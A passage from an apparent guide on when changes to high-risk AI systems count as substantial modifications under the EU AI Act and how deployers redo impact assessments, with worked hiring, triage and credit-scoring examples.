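Crossing a threshold should probably always lead to a review, but staying below it shouldn't count as proof that a change is immaterial. The city might set limits for total wrongful rejections, the error rate in each large group and the share of rejections that recruiters check. It could also keep a short list of changes that always need a review, such as a new purpose or a new type of data, and use the four questions for everything else.

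### Whether a fall in risk needs a review

California's definition of a material change covers only changes for the worse, whereas the GDPR refers to any "change of the risk". Schnurr similarly reads the AI Act's definition of substantial modification as covering changes that either raise or lower risk. In the banking rules, the numerical thresholds for changes to an existing model apply only when measured risk falls. A lower risk estimate can let a bank hold less capital, so its supervisor wants to know whether the loans have become safer or the model now underestimates their risk.

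A deployer has a similar reason to check apparent improvements. Complaints may fall because the complaints address no longer works, and the average error rate may fall while the rate for a small group rises. The hospital's System A did improve, but the change could still delay alarms for some elderly patients.

A real fall in risk can also make a safeguard unnecessary. Having recruiters read every rejection costs money and exposes personal information to more people, so the city may have good reason to have them read fewer. A short review that confirms the improvement and checks each affected group is enough if the city keeps its safeguards as they are. If it wants to relax a safeguard, it should recalculate the residual risk first.

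Suppose a new version of the hiring tool halves its wrongful rejections from 400 to 200 a year. If recruiters still check every rejection and catch three-quarters of the mistakes, 50 people a year are wrongly turned away. If the city ends the checks because the tool has improved, all 200 are turned away, twice the 100 it originally accepted. Having recruiters check a random two-thirds of the rejections would bring the number back to about 100, but somebody would have to decide that saving the recruiters' time is worth wrongly turning away another 50 people a year.

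## When a change makes the system legally new

Most changes that lead an organisation to revise its impact assessment don't require the provider to repeat its conformity assessment. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment only after a substantial modification, when the law treats the system as new. The loss of the city's recruiter, for example, isn't a substantial modification because nobody has changed the software.

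Providers of hiring, credit and benefits tools don't have to repeat the conformity assessment by any fixed date. Some other high-risk systems need a certificate from an outside body, and that certificate lasts at most five years, or four for systems listed in Annex III. Providers of hiring tools assess their own tools and receive no certificate that could expire. If they never make a substantial modification, the first conformity assessment can remain valid for as long as the tool is on sale.

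### The definition in Article 3(23)

In the amended text from Osborne Clarke, a change is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

1. It happens after the system has gone on the market or into service.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
3. It affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, or it modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

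The requirements in the third condition cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They concern how the provider designs and documents the system. A resignation at the city therefore doesn't meet this condition, but an update that removes the button for overruling a rejection might.

The word "affects" is hard to apply. The most sensible reading is that a change affects compliance if the earlier evidence may no longer prove that the system complies. The Act's preamble supports this by referring to changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. If the word covered every effect, a small gain in accuracy would require a new conformity assessment. Limiting it to actual breaches would achieve little, because a provider must correct a breach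 anyway.

Intended purpose depends on what the provider has written, including in sales materials. If the instructions describe a tool for entry-level jobs but the brochure recommends it for "every vacancy", both documents count under the definition, so a deployer should keep the brochure.

The law is less clear when people use an unchanged system for a new purpose. If the city's managers start using old scores to decide promotions, nobody has altered the tool, and Article 3(23) refers to "a change to an AI system". On a literal reading, the managers have breached the duty to follow the tool's instructions but haven't modified it. But a neighbouring rule on systems that are not yet high-risk applies as soon as someone modifies the intended purpose, and Schnurr reads that rule as requiring no technical change. It would be odd to treat a new purpose more leniently when the system is already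 high-risk. On either reading, the managers can't simply keep using the scores for promotions.

### The Blue Guide's three criteria

The idea of substantial modification comes from EU product law. The European Commission's Blue Guide of 2022, a non-binding guide to that law, treats a modified product as new if it meets three criteria, which Schnurr sets out:

- Its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee.
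- The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
- Someone makes the product available or, where the relevant law covers this, puts it into service.

Unlike the second criterion, which concerns risk, the AI Act's definition concerns compliance. An update could reduce wrongful rejections in every group but stop the tool from recording events that the Act requires it to log. That update would affect compliance even though it may lower the risk to applicants. The Act also differs from the third criterion, because Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment even if the current deployer keeps using the modified system.

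The Blue Guide does not require a manufacturer to repeat tests or rewrite documents for aspects of the product that the modification does not affect. It also allows software updates to count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. If authorities take the same approach to AI, a provider that adds video scoring to a hiring tool would have to test the new feature and its effect on the rankings, but could reuse its evidence about parts of the tool that work as before.

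### Changes that the provider planned

Article 43(4) exempts some changes to systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain the technical solutions that keep the system compliant as it changes.

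Planning can also benefit providers of systems that don't learn in use, because the general definition excludes any change the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment. But the definition doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be.

A hypothetical provider plans to retrain its hiring tool every January on the previous year's applications. Under the plan, it will release each new version only if the rate of wrongful rejections stays below 5 per cent in every large group. In the first year, the highest group rate is 4.5 per cent, so the retraining follows the plan. In the second year, the rate among people with career gaps reaches 6 per cent. If the provider releases that version anyway, it can't rely on the plan and has to assess whether the change affects compliance.

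Deployers can see at least part of such a plan. Article 13 of the Act requires the instructions for use to describe the changes the provider has determined in advance. The city can therefore check whether the instructions describe an update like the one in March. If they don't, the city should ask the provider why it did not carry out a new conformity assessment.

A planned change may still make an impact assessment out of date. In the first year of the example, an increase in the error rate from 4 to 4.5 per cent would be within the provider's limit. But even with two recruiters catching three-quarters of the mistakes, it could mean about 112 wrongful rejections a year instead of the 100 that the city accepted.

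### How a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk.
- It modifies the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

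A contract can allocate the duties differently in the first case. The Article doesn't mention contracts in the other two, so a city that rebuilds its hiring tool probably can't use a contract to shift the duties to the supplier.

The new provider must ensure the system meets all requirements for high-risk systems, carry out the conformity assessment, run a quality management system, register the system in the EU database, monitor it in use and report serious incidents. Few personnel departments could do this. The city would remain a deployer, so it would still need a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

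The original supplier stops being the provider of "that specific AI system" but remains the provider of the copies its other customers use. It must help the new provider with technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing, subject to the protection of trade secrets. This duty doesn't apply if the supplier has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The exception makes sense for a general chatbot but hardly fits a hiring tool, which was high-risk from the start.

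Schnurr notes that the Act doesn't appear to require whoever modifies a system to tell the original provider. The city should tell its supplier anyway, since the supplier can't help with a change it doesn't know about and may send updates that no longer suit the city's version.

A deployer can also become a provider by giving a general-purpose assistant a high-risk purpose. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company connects such an assistant to a program that reads CVs and returns a ranked shortlist, which makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. In another, the company offers the assistant to all employees, and some personnel staff use it to summarise CVs and compare candidates' skills but still rank the candidates by hand. Schnurr considers this case unclear. A low threshold for becoming a provider would include many ordinary users of chatbots, while a high one would leave some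 AI-assisted hiring without a conformity assessment.

A reviewer should therefore ask staff which tools they use. The list of systems the city bought for recruitment won't include a general assistant that a recruiter uses to compare candidates.

### A recruitment tool and its variants

Schnurr works through the example of a retailer that buys a tool to screen job applications. The vendor's conformity assessment covers ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs against a defined skills profile. The retailer's personnel department then starts using the tool to assess existing employees for promotion. It adds performance review and attendance data and a feature that analyses video recordings. Schnurr also describes four smaller changes. The table includes additional arguments for and against treating each change as a substantial modification.

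| Change | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for promotions and adds data and video analysis | The purpose, data and functions are all new | None, unless the vendor's assessment covered these changes |
| The retailer uses the tool for all advertised jobs | The vendor assessed it only for entry-level retail jobs | The data, functions and general purpose are the same |
| The retailer retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications | Performance may shift between demographic groups | The data are of the same kind, and the vendor may have planned retraining |
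| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off | Different people reach the shortlist | The vendor supplied these settings, and the code and training data are the same |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | Accuracy changes significantly | The vendor may have planned and tested such replacements |

The retailer is a private company without a FRIA, so the document to revise is its data protection impact assessment (DPIA).

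Using the tool for promotions is likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. Annex III lists promotion decisions as well as recruitment, and Schnurr suggests that a move from one listed use to another can be presumed substantial. The retailer also has to reassess the impact in full, because its employees face different harms than outside applicants do and may find it harder to refuse to record a video.

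Extending the tool to all jobs is a less clear case, because its purpose expands but stays within one listed use. The vendor's description of the tool is the best guide. If it limits the tool to entry-level retail jobs, using it to select accountants goes beyond the intended purpose. If it describes the tool as suitable for recruitment generally, the extension probably isn't a substantial modification. In either case, the retailer should revise its DPIA, because it hasn't considered how the tool treats accountants.

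If the retailer retrains the tool in a way the vendor didn't plan for, and accuracy changes for some group, the retailer could become the provider even though its staff regard the retraining as maintenance. The retailer should test the new version on each group before using it. If the results are as good as before for every group, a note in the DPIA is enough. If they are worse for any group, the retailer has to redo the analysis for that group, even if the vendor's plan allowed the retraining.

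Changing the settings is probably not a substantial modification if the new values are within the range that the vendor assessed. For example, if the vendor tested cut-offs from 50 to 70 points, a cut-off of 55 should be covered, but 30 might not be. Either way, the change can affect applicants. A lower cut-off lets more people through, which may reduce wrongful rejections but gives recruiters more applications to read. More weight on uninterrupted employment would harm people with career gaps. The retailer should revise the DPIA if it changes the weights in this way, and check that recruiters can handle the extra applications if it lowers the cut-off.

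Of the four smaller changes, replacing the underlying model is the most likely to make the system legally new, because it can affect accuracy, which is one of the Act's requirements. The exemption for systems that continue to learn doesn't fit well, because the vendor installed a different model. The vendor would need to show that it had planned the replacement. Because the vendor made the change, it remains the provider and the retailer remains a deployer. The retailer still needs to revise its DPIA, which relied on the old model's accuracy.

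### When two organisations change the same system

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease among older people, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month. It also adds constraints to reduce unequal treatment by age and a feature that explains how a patient could have received a different score. Meanwhile, the hospital's engineers make their own changes without the provider's oversight. Accuracy stays stable, but the explanations become useless to clinicians, many of whom think the system is no longer the one the provider tested.

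Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same if its function, the requirements that define how it should work, and how well it meets them all stay the same. On this test, the hospital has a new system unless the provider had planned for the changes, because the new constraints and explanations alter the requirements. The test is useful for noticing changes that don't show up in an accuracy figure. But taken literally, it is stricter than the Act, since even an improvement would change how well the system meets its requirements. Ferrario presents it as a way to think about audits and hasn't validated it as a compliance procedure.

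It can also be hard to identify the new provider, as in this example. If the fault comes from both organisations' changes combined, neither change may have been substantial alone, and Article 25 has no rule for this situation. The hospital should keep a dated record of its engineers' changes and test the system after each one, so that it can at least tell which change caused a problem.

### Planned changes in medical devices

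US law lets manufacturers get planned changes to a medical device authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, with its application for the device or for a later change to it. Under FDA guidance, the plan describes the intended modifications, the method for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application, but other changes may need one.

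Planning changes in advance helps under both the US rules and the AI Act, but a US manufacturer needs the agency to approve its plan. Under the AI Act, a hiring tool's provider writes its plan as part of an assessment it carries out itself, so a plan that allows too much may go unchallenged before the tool is in use.

The EU's guidance on medical devices gives examples of significant and non-significant software changes, along with a flowchart, as Schnurr explains. It helps manufacturers judge whether a device that relies on a certificate from before the current medical device rules can still do so after a change. Schnurr suggests similar lists for AI. They would be easier to use than the definition alone, but they can't settle a case like retraining, which may be harmless one year and harmful the next.

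### The Cyber Resilience Act's test for software updates

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation on the security of digital products, defines substantial modification much as the AI Act does. Its preamble, which Springlex reproduces, treats an unforeseen modification as substantial if it "may imply" that the product no longer meets the security requirements. This wording supports the middle reading of "affects" in the AI Act.

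Under the draft guidance that Schnurr discusses, the test for a software update is whether it introduces new or increased risks that the original risk assessment didn't anticipate. Relevant factors include new attack routes or scenarios and changes in the likelihood or impact of known risks. For example, an option that keeps users logged in might let someone who steals a laptop get into its owner's accounts, while a fix that only blocks malformed input should leave the risks the same or lower.

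The test is narrower than the AI Act's because it concerns security, but a provider of a hiring tool can adapt the method. The provider would ask whether an update creates a new way to reject someone wrongly, exposes a new group to wrongful rejection, or makes a known harm more likely or more serious. Engineers can answer these questions more easily than the question of whether "compliance is affected".

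Linklaters reports that, under the draft guidance, whoever makes or commissions a substantial modification becomes the manufacturer. But Article 25 of the AI Act refers only to those who "make" the modification. If the city pays a consultant to add video scoring, the city should assume it will be the new provider, since it decides on the change and uses the result.

The final guidance appeared on 27 July 2026 with 67 practical examples, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The guidance is non-binding, and the AI Act has no equivalent yet. A Commission text that EOC reposted as *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on substantial modification as planned, but the Commission doesn't appear to have published them as of early December 2026. Until it does,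 the answers about the recruitment tool remain provisional.

### Whether providers can plan their way out of review

A provider can decide how broadly to define its initial conformity assessment. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice because it determines how often the system will need a new assessment and who will have to do it. Critics could object that a broad definition also lets a provider escape review. For example, a provider might describe its hiring tool as suitable for all jobs and reserve the right to install any future model. If that were enough, even replacing the whole model would count as a planned change.

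Blanket permission to change a system arguably doesn't qualify for the exemption in Article 43(4), which requires the provider to determine the changes to the system and its performance in advance. A provider can't do that for a model that doesn't exist yet, but it could commit to tests and limits that any new model must meet. A broad assessment also needs more evidence, because a provider that claims its tool works for all jobs has to support that claim for drivers and accountants as well as shop assistants. The provider's risk management and monitoring duties continue after every planned change.

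Schnurr adds that too strict a rule would discourage improvements. If every retraining required a new conformity assessment, a provider might leave a known fault in place for a year to avoid the work.

These replies are convincing for a detailed plan with measurable limits. They are less convincing for hiring tools in practice, because the provider judges its own plan and an authority may never ask to see it. Ferrario recommends that providers state the intended purpose in more precise, testable terms. This would help because a deployer could then check the claim. A deployer can also refuse to buy a tool if the provider promises "continuous improvement" in the instructions without explaining what may change and within what limits.

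### Systems already in use when the rules begin

Under Article 111(2), as amended, the Act's high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market or in service before the relevant start date only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. The date is 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit and benefits tools. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

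According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the exemption also covers later copies of a system if one copy of the same type and model was lawfully sold or first used before the date and the design remains unchanged. A provider could sell a hiring tool to one shop in November 2027 and to a hundred others in 2029 without a conformity assessment. Because the Article refers to "operators", which includes deployers, a bank that first buys an older credit scoring tool in 2029 could argue that it doesn't need a FRIA either. The argument follows from the text, though it fits poorly with the purpose of assessing each new use.

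The original Act's preamble describes a significant change in design as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. That test is hard to apply to an older tool, because if the provider never carried out a conformity assessment, there is no document in which it could have planned later changes. A provider that wants to rely on the exemption should at least record the tool's design and performance on the start date. Otherwise it will struggle to show later that the design is unchanged.

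The exemption also gives providers a reason to postpone improvements. Suppose a vendor could halve wrongful rejections by replacing the underlying model in 2028. The replacement might bring the tool under the full rules, while the old version could stay on sale without having to meet them. A shop that uses the old version should ask whether the vendor is withholding updates for this reason.

The city's exemption ends by August 2030 if its hiring tool is "intended to be used by public authorities". A tool designed for town halls clearly meets that condition. If the tool is sold to both shops and cities, the vendor's sales materials may again affect the answer, and the city would be unwise to plan on a permanent exemption.

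The exemption doesn't extend to the GDPR, so the duty to review the DPIA continues for older tools.

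## Redoing the assessment

After a material change, an organisation has to find out what the change does to people and decide again whether to use the system. Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR sets out the steps. A workable order is to:

1. decide whether to keep using the system during the review;
2. decide how much of the assessment to redo;
3. get the facts from the provider;
4. consult the people affected;
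5. rate each risk again;
6. choose mitigations;
7. decide whether the use is still justified.

The organisation first decides whether and how to use the system during the review, because the system may harm more people in the meantime. The organisation may have to go back a step, for instance if the people it consults describe a harm that nobody had thought of.

### Repeated review in the HUDERIA method

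HUDERIA is a method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and it isn't legally binding. The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides the work into four elements: an analysis of the system's context and risk factors, consultation, the assessment of each impact, and a mitigation plan.

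The organisation plans how it will monitor and reassess the system in each phase of its life, until the system is retired. It should reassess more often where conditions change quickly. In a review, it may change the order of the four elements or repeat only some of them.

HUDERIA's flexibility is also its main weakness, because the Council of Europe leaves the triggers, thresholds and monitoring arrangements to each organisation. One bank could redo its whole analysis every year and another could reread its own every five years, and both could claim to follow HUDERIA. Anyone judging a review therefore needs to see the organisation's own plan. The method also has no separate step for deciding whether to keep using a system during a review.

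### An invented credit-scoring case

In this invented example, a bank uses a scoring system to decide on 40,000 loan applications a year. The system refuses 800 applicants who would have repaid, or 2 per cent of the total, and the bank accepted this risk in its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

In January the bank extends the system to another 10,000 applicants a year, all self-employed. Loan officers used to assess these applications by hand. The provider's instructions cover self-employed borrowers, so the new use is within the intended purpose and the bank remains a deployer. In April the bank discovers that the system wrongly refuses 6 per cent of the new group.

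| Applicants | Applications a year | Wrongful refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | 40,000 | 800 | 2% |
| Self-employed | 10,000 | 600 | 6% |
| Both groups | 50,000 | 1,400 | 2.8% |

A manager who watched only the overall rate would see it rise from 2 to 2.8 per cent, and an alarm set at 3 per cent would not go off. Yet the system now makes 75 per cent more wrongful refusals. Self-employed people make up a fifth of the applicants but receive 43 per cent of the wrongful refusals.

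The overall rate does not show this because the original group, with a rate of 2 per cent, is four times as large. A smaller new group would affect the overall rate even less. With only 1,000 self-employed applicants, it would be 2.1 per cent, although each of them would still face a 6 per cent risk.

### Using the system during the review

During the review, the bank can keep using the system as before, narrow its use or stop using it. The choice depends on how much harm the system may do in that time and on what would replace it.

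Continuing to use the system during the review makes sense if the harm is minor and easy to put right, or if the review will take only a few days. Here the system wrongly refuses about 50 self-employed people a month, so it would wrongly refuse about 150 more during a three-month review. The bank could hardly defend continuing to use it if it has another way to handle their applications.

Narrowing the use works when the organisation knows which part of it causes the problem. The bank could return the self-employed applications to its loan officers and keep the system for everyone else. But suppose an earlier internal study found that officers wrongly refused 4 per cent of self-employed applicants. Over three months that is 100 people instead of 150, so narrowing the use would reduce the harm but not remove it. It also requires enough officers who still know how to assess applications.

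Stopping the system completely is the right choice when the harm is severe or irreversible, or when nobody can tell how far the problem reaches. If the bank suspected that the same fault affected its original applicants, it couldn't rely on the 2 per cent figure for them either. But stopping might make 40,000 people a year wait longer for a loan. Article 26(5) of the AI Act will require deployers to suspend a system that presents a risk as the Act defines it, so the bank may not have a choice.

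The bank decides to narrow the use. Any interim decision, whatever the organisation chooses, needs an end date and a named person who must renew it. Otherwise a temporary decision to carry on can last for years, and the organisation will have accepted the higher risk without anyone deciding to.

### Partial or full reassessment

A partial reassessment is faster, which matters if the harm continues during the review. If the bank had left the system in use for everyone, about 70 self-employed people would have missed out on a loan during a six-week partial review, and about 300 during a six-month full review. A partial review also lets the assessors spend their time on the new group instead of rewriting sections that are still correct.

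The argument for a full reassessment is that the people who decide what a partial one covers may not know what else has changed. They will usually review the sections that mention the change and trust the rest. After three partial updates in three years, the FRIA may consist of sections that are each correct but describe different versions of the system.

The bank can reduce this danger by checking whether each conclusion in the old assessment depends on who applies, what data they supply or who checks the decisions. It could easily overlook the effect of shared staff. If the officers who handle complaints from the original applicants move to the self-employed applications, more than 800 of the original group may lose a loan each year, even though the system has not changed for them. The new assessment should therefore cover the complaints process for both groups.

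A partial reassessment seems right for the bank, because the purpose and the software are the same and the bank knows which group is new. The bank's final decision should still cover the use as a whole. If the assessors also find errors in the original group's figures, they should redo the full assessment.

The bank also has to update its data protection impact assessment (DPIA), but that alone wouldn't be enough. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, quotes Mantelero's criticism that assessors who examine other rights through a DPIA end up justifying their decisions in data protection terms. For example, a DPIA might record that a plumber's income data were inaccurate but not that she lost a contract because she couldn't buy a van. ENNHRI also warns against leaving a FRIA solely to the data protection officer, and recommends including people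 with expertise in fundamental rights.

### Getting the facts from the provider

The bank should send the provider a short list of questions and a deadline. General questions about whether the system is "fair" or "suitable" invite general answers, so the list should ask for facts that could change the decision:

- How many self-employed people were in the training and test data?
- What share of them did the system wrongly refuse in the provider's tests?
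- How does it treat irregular income?
- Which version did the provider test, and does the bank use the same one?
- Does the provider plan a correction, and when?

Article 13 of the AI Act will entitle the bank to part of this, because the instructions for use must describe, where appropriate, how the system performs for the specific groups it is meant to be used on. The contract may entitle the bank to more, and so may the provider's GDPR duties if the provider is a processor.

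If the provider cites trade secrets and refuses to answer, the bank can ask for less sensitive information, such as the error rate for self-employed people, which it can learn without seeing the formula. It could also let an independent tester examine the details under a confidentiality agreement. The Council of Europe recognises that the technical complexity and opacity of AI can leave the parties with very unequal information, but it suggests documenting the system and informing the people affected, which doesn't help a deployer whose provider won't share information.

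The bank can also test the system itself. Its figure of 6 per cent comes from a random sample of 500 self-employed applications, in which officers found 30 wrongful refusals. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 4 and 8 per cent, or 400 to 800 people a year. The bank could narrow this range with a larger sample. It could also submit pairs of fictional applications that differ only in how regularly the income arrives. These tests can show much of what the system does, but not whether the next version will behave the same way.

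If important questions remain open, the bank should plan for the upper end of the range and not treat missing information as a sign of low risk. Whoever makes the final decision needs a list of the conclusions that rest on guesses. They can then decide not to use the system on the self-employed until the provider answers, or choose another provider. If the bank can't even roughly estimate how often the system harms people, it has no basis for accepting the risk and should stop that use.

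A provider's refusal to answer is easier to deal with before the bank signs a contract. At renewal, the bank could require test results for each major group of applicants and the right to end the contract without penalty if the provider withholds them.

### Consulting the people affected

Consultation can explain a pattern that the bank sees only in its data. For example, self-employed applicants might say that clients often pay them in a few large sums a year. The bank would then have a reason to test whether the system treats months without income as a sign of financial trouble.

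The bank would probably do best to interview refused applicants and then run a short survey, with an association of self-employed workers helping to find participants. Ten interviews may reveal a cause but not how common it is. A survey can show how common a problem is, provided the bank already knows what to ask. The association can respond quickly and may have seen similar complaints about other banks, but its members may be better established than the applicants with the most to lose.

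The Council of Europe recommends paying particular attention to people who face a disproportionate risk or have little influence over the system. It also asks assessors to consider how their own background limits what they notice. For example, a team of salaried bank employees could easily assume that everyone has a payslip.

HUDERIA treats consultation as optional, with more participation where the risks are greater. ENNHRI wants consultation to continue throughout the process. For a review, this means going back to the self-employed applicants with the proposed mitigations, because they may see why one won't work. For example, a six-week appeal wouldn't help an applicant who needs to pay for materials by Friday.

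Timing also determines whether consultation can affect the outcome. In a policy brief, the Spanish consumer federation CECU (2025) calls for affected people to have real influence over decisions and for assessments to include the option of halting a deployment. If the bank has already signed a contract for the next version and announced the date, the people it consults can change little beyond details such as the wording of the refusal letter.

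### Rating each right separately

A deployer can rate the risks again using the method in Mantelero's 2026 advice note, which is designed to fit the AI Act but isn't official guidance on it. As Rijo explains, the assessor rates the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, without turning the result into a number.

In the 2024 paper, Mantelero builds each rating from four indicators. Likelihood combines probability, which is how likely the harm is, with exposure, which is how much of the affected group it may reach. Severity combines gravity, which is how serious the harm is, with the effort needed to overcome or reverse it. A table with four levels on each side then combines likelihood and severity into one rating for each right.

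The method doesn't average the ratings of different rights, because a small effect on one right doesn't make up for a serious effect on another. Suppose the bank numbered the four levels from 1 to 4, then rated four rights low and consumer protection very high. The average would be 1.6, between low and medium. The bank could lower it further by adding rights that the system hardly affects.

The same reasoning applies to groups of people. Mantelero measures exposure within the affected group, so the bank has to consider what share of the 10,000 self-employed applicants the system harms, not of all 50,000. 600 people would be too few to notice if the bank compared them with the country's whole population.

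The bank might rate consumer protection, a right that Mantelero's note links to credit scoring, as follows. The ratings are invented.

| Indicator | Original group | Self-employed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Very high | Very high | Some wrongful refusals are certain in both groups |
| Exposure | Low | Low | The system wrongly refuses 2% and 6%, a small share of each group |
| Gravity | Medium | High | A self-employed person may lose equipment, contracts and income |
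| Effort to reverse | Medium | High | Other lenders may refuse the same person for the same reason |

The exposure rating is the same for both groups, although the error rate is three times as high for the self-employed, because four verbal levels are too coarse to show the difference. HUDERIA has the same problem, because the Council of Europe also describes exposure as low when an impact reaches only a small fraction of a group. Only the severity rating rises in this example, so no rating would have changed if the harm had been equally serious for both groups. The bank should therefore write the actual error rate and number of people next to each verbal rating, and treat a tripled rate as important even if the level stays the same.

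The last row of the table depends on what other banks do. HUDERIA includes the question of whether a system adds to the harm done by similar systems. If three banks each wrongly refused 6 per cent of self-employed applicants and their mistakes were unrelated, about 1 good applicant in 4,600 would be turned down by all three. If all three used the same system and data, it could be almost 1 in 17. The bank's own error rate is the same in both situations, but in the second, going to a competitor doesn't help a wrongly refused applicant.

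The Catalan Data Protection Authority's *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025) describes how a network of data protection officers developed and tested the method with Mantelero, and produced a template and four use cases. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the authority released a free desktop tool that rates the four indicators for each affected right. The use cases are evidence that organisations can apply the method, but not that two assessors would give the same ratings. The bank could have two people rate each right independently and discuss any differences. It should also keep the original definitions of the levels, because otherwise a rating may change only because a different person assessed it.

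HUDERIA is less strict and allows numerical scores, matrices or written rules. Numbers make it easier to compare years, but a total score can hide a serious harm to one group. The bank can get most of the advantages of both verbal ratings and numbers by keeping a verbal rating for each right and actual counts for each group.

The two methods leave room for disagreement about how much likelihood should matter when the bank chooses which risk to deal with first. ENNHRI argues that severity should matter more than likelihood, and that a very severe harm should get priority even if it is unlikely. This seems sensible for harms that an organisation can't undo. For less serious harms, ignoring likelihood could lead the bank to spend its budget on a rare inconvenience while hundreds of people lose loans.

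### Choosing mitigations

The Council of Europe ranks measures in four levels, from most to least preferred: avoiding a harm, reducing it, restoring people to their earlier position, and compensating them. A review of a system in use often needs measures from several levels at once, because some people have already suffered the harm. For example, the bank wrongly refused about 150 self-employed applicants between January and April.

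| Measure | Level | Effect on the self-employed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers decide these applications by hand | Avoid the system's errors | About 400 wrongful refusals a year | Slower, and officers make mistakes too |
| The provider retrains the system | Reduce | Unknown until someone tests the new version | May take months and may change results for other applicants |
| The bank accepts lower scores from this group | Reduce | Fewer wrongful refusals | More loans to people who can't repay |
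| Officers review every refusal | Reduce | About 300 wrongful refusals, if they correct half | Depends on officers disagreeing with the system |
| The bank reopens refusals since January | Restore | Helps people who still need the loan | Too late for some |
| The bank refunds the extra interest people paid elsewhere | Compensate | Covers a measurable loss | Can't bring back a lost contract |

Reviewing every refusal leaves the fewest wrongful refusals among the measures with a known effect. It reduces the 600 to 300, so the system would wrongly refuse 1,100 people a year in both groups. But this assumes that reviewers correct half of the wrongful refusals, which the bank has to test in use. eucrim's *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* summarises a report by the EU's fundamental rights agency, which found that organisations often rely heavily on human oversight. Such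 oversight may fail if staff trust the system too much or miss its errors.

The bank should reopen the old refusals whatever it decides about future applications, because a better procedure for new applicants doesn't help people who have already been refused a loan. Officers can start before the review ends, with the cases in which irregular income seems to have caused the refusal.

The Council of Europe notes that introducing a system gradually can also be a mitigation. If the bank had started with 1,000 self-employed applicants and paused to check the results, it would have wrongly refused about 60 people instead of 150. Sixty would still have been enough to notice the problem, since an error rate of 2 per cent would have produced only about 20.

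### Deciding again whether the use is justified

The last step is to decide again whether to allow the use, and the people who decide must be free to say no. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, says that an assessment should inform the decision to deploy a system, not justify it afterwards. This is harder in a review than before first use, because the bank has already paid for the system and trained its staff. The manager who proposed the extension shouldn't decide alone whether it continues.

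HUDERIA has "zero questions" for deciding whether an organisation should use AI at all. They cover whether existing processes would do the job better, whether the effects are fair across groups, whether the data are good enough, and whether the organisation has the staff and money to control the risks. The organisation can ask them again when it plans mitigations, including during a later review. Mantelero also reconsiders the alternatives to AI at the end of the assessment.

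The overall rate would mislead the bank's decision-makers a second time. With manual review, 1,100 wrongful refusals among 50,000 applicants is 2.2 per cent, close to the 2 per cent the bank originally accepted. But the system would still wrongly refuse 300 more people than before, all of them self-employed. The wrongful refusal rate for self-employed applicants would be 3 per cent, 1.5 times the rate for everyone else.

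The system also has to be compared with officers working by hand, who wrongly refused about 400 self-employed people a year. With manual review, the system would wrongly refuse an estimated 300 if reviewers correct half of its errors, as assumed. They have to correct more than a third for the system to have any advantage. If the true error rate is 8 per cent, correcting half would leave 400 wrongful refusals, no better than working by hand. These uncertainties weaken the case for the system.

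The bank has three realistic options. It can return self-employed applicants to its officers permanently, which is the safest choice if the provider doesn't respond and the officers have time. It can use the system for all 10,000 applications with manual review, which saves work but risks harming hundreds of people if the review fails. Or it can start with 1,000 and expand only if officers correct enough of the errors. The third option seems best, because it limits the harm while the bank finds out whether its main assumption is true. The bank should record its reasons for continuing, and the decision should lapse on a fixed date unless someone renews it.

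Sometimes a reassessment shows that the system should no longer be used. ENNHRI recommends against deploying a system that is incompatible with fundamental rights or no longer serves its purpose. It cites Rotterdam, where a human rights assessment concluded that the city should not use a fraud detection system because of doubts about whether it could be transparent and lawful enough. Better accuracy alone wouldn't have resolved those doubts. Similarly, if the bank can't explain to refused applicants what counted against them, a lower error rate isn't a sufficient reason to keep using the system.

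### Which entries change

If the bank resumes the wider use with manual review, it has to revise all six elements of the FRIA, even though the reassessment was only partial. The DPIA headings below follow the template from DPD en xarxa.

| Document and entry | Before the extension | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| FRIA: work process | The system decides on applications from the original group | It also scores self-employed applicants, and officers check their refusals |
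| FRIA: period and frequency | 40,000 applications a year | Up to 50,000, starting with 1,000 from the new group |
| FRIA: people affected | Mostly salaried applicants | Self-employed applicants as a separate group |
| FRIA: specific harms | 800 wrongful refusals a year | At full use, 1,400 before manual review and an estimated 1,100 after it, with rates for each group and the possible loss of business income |
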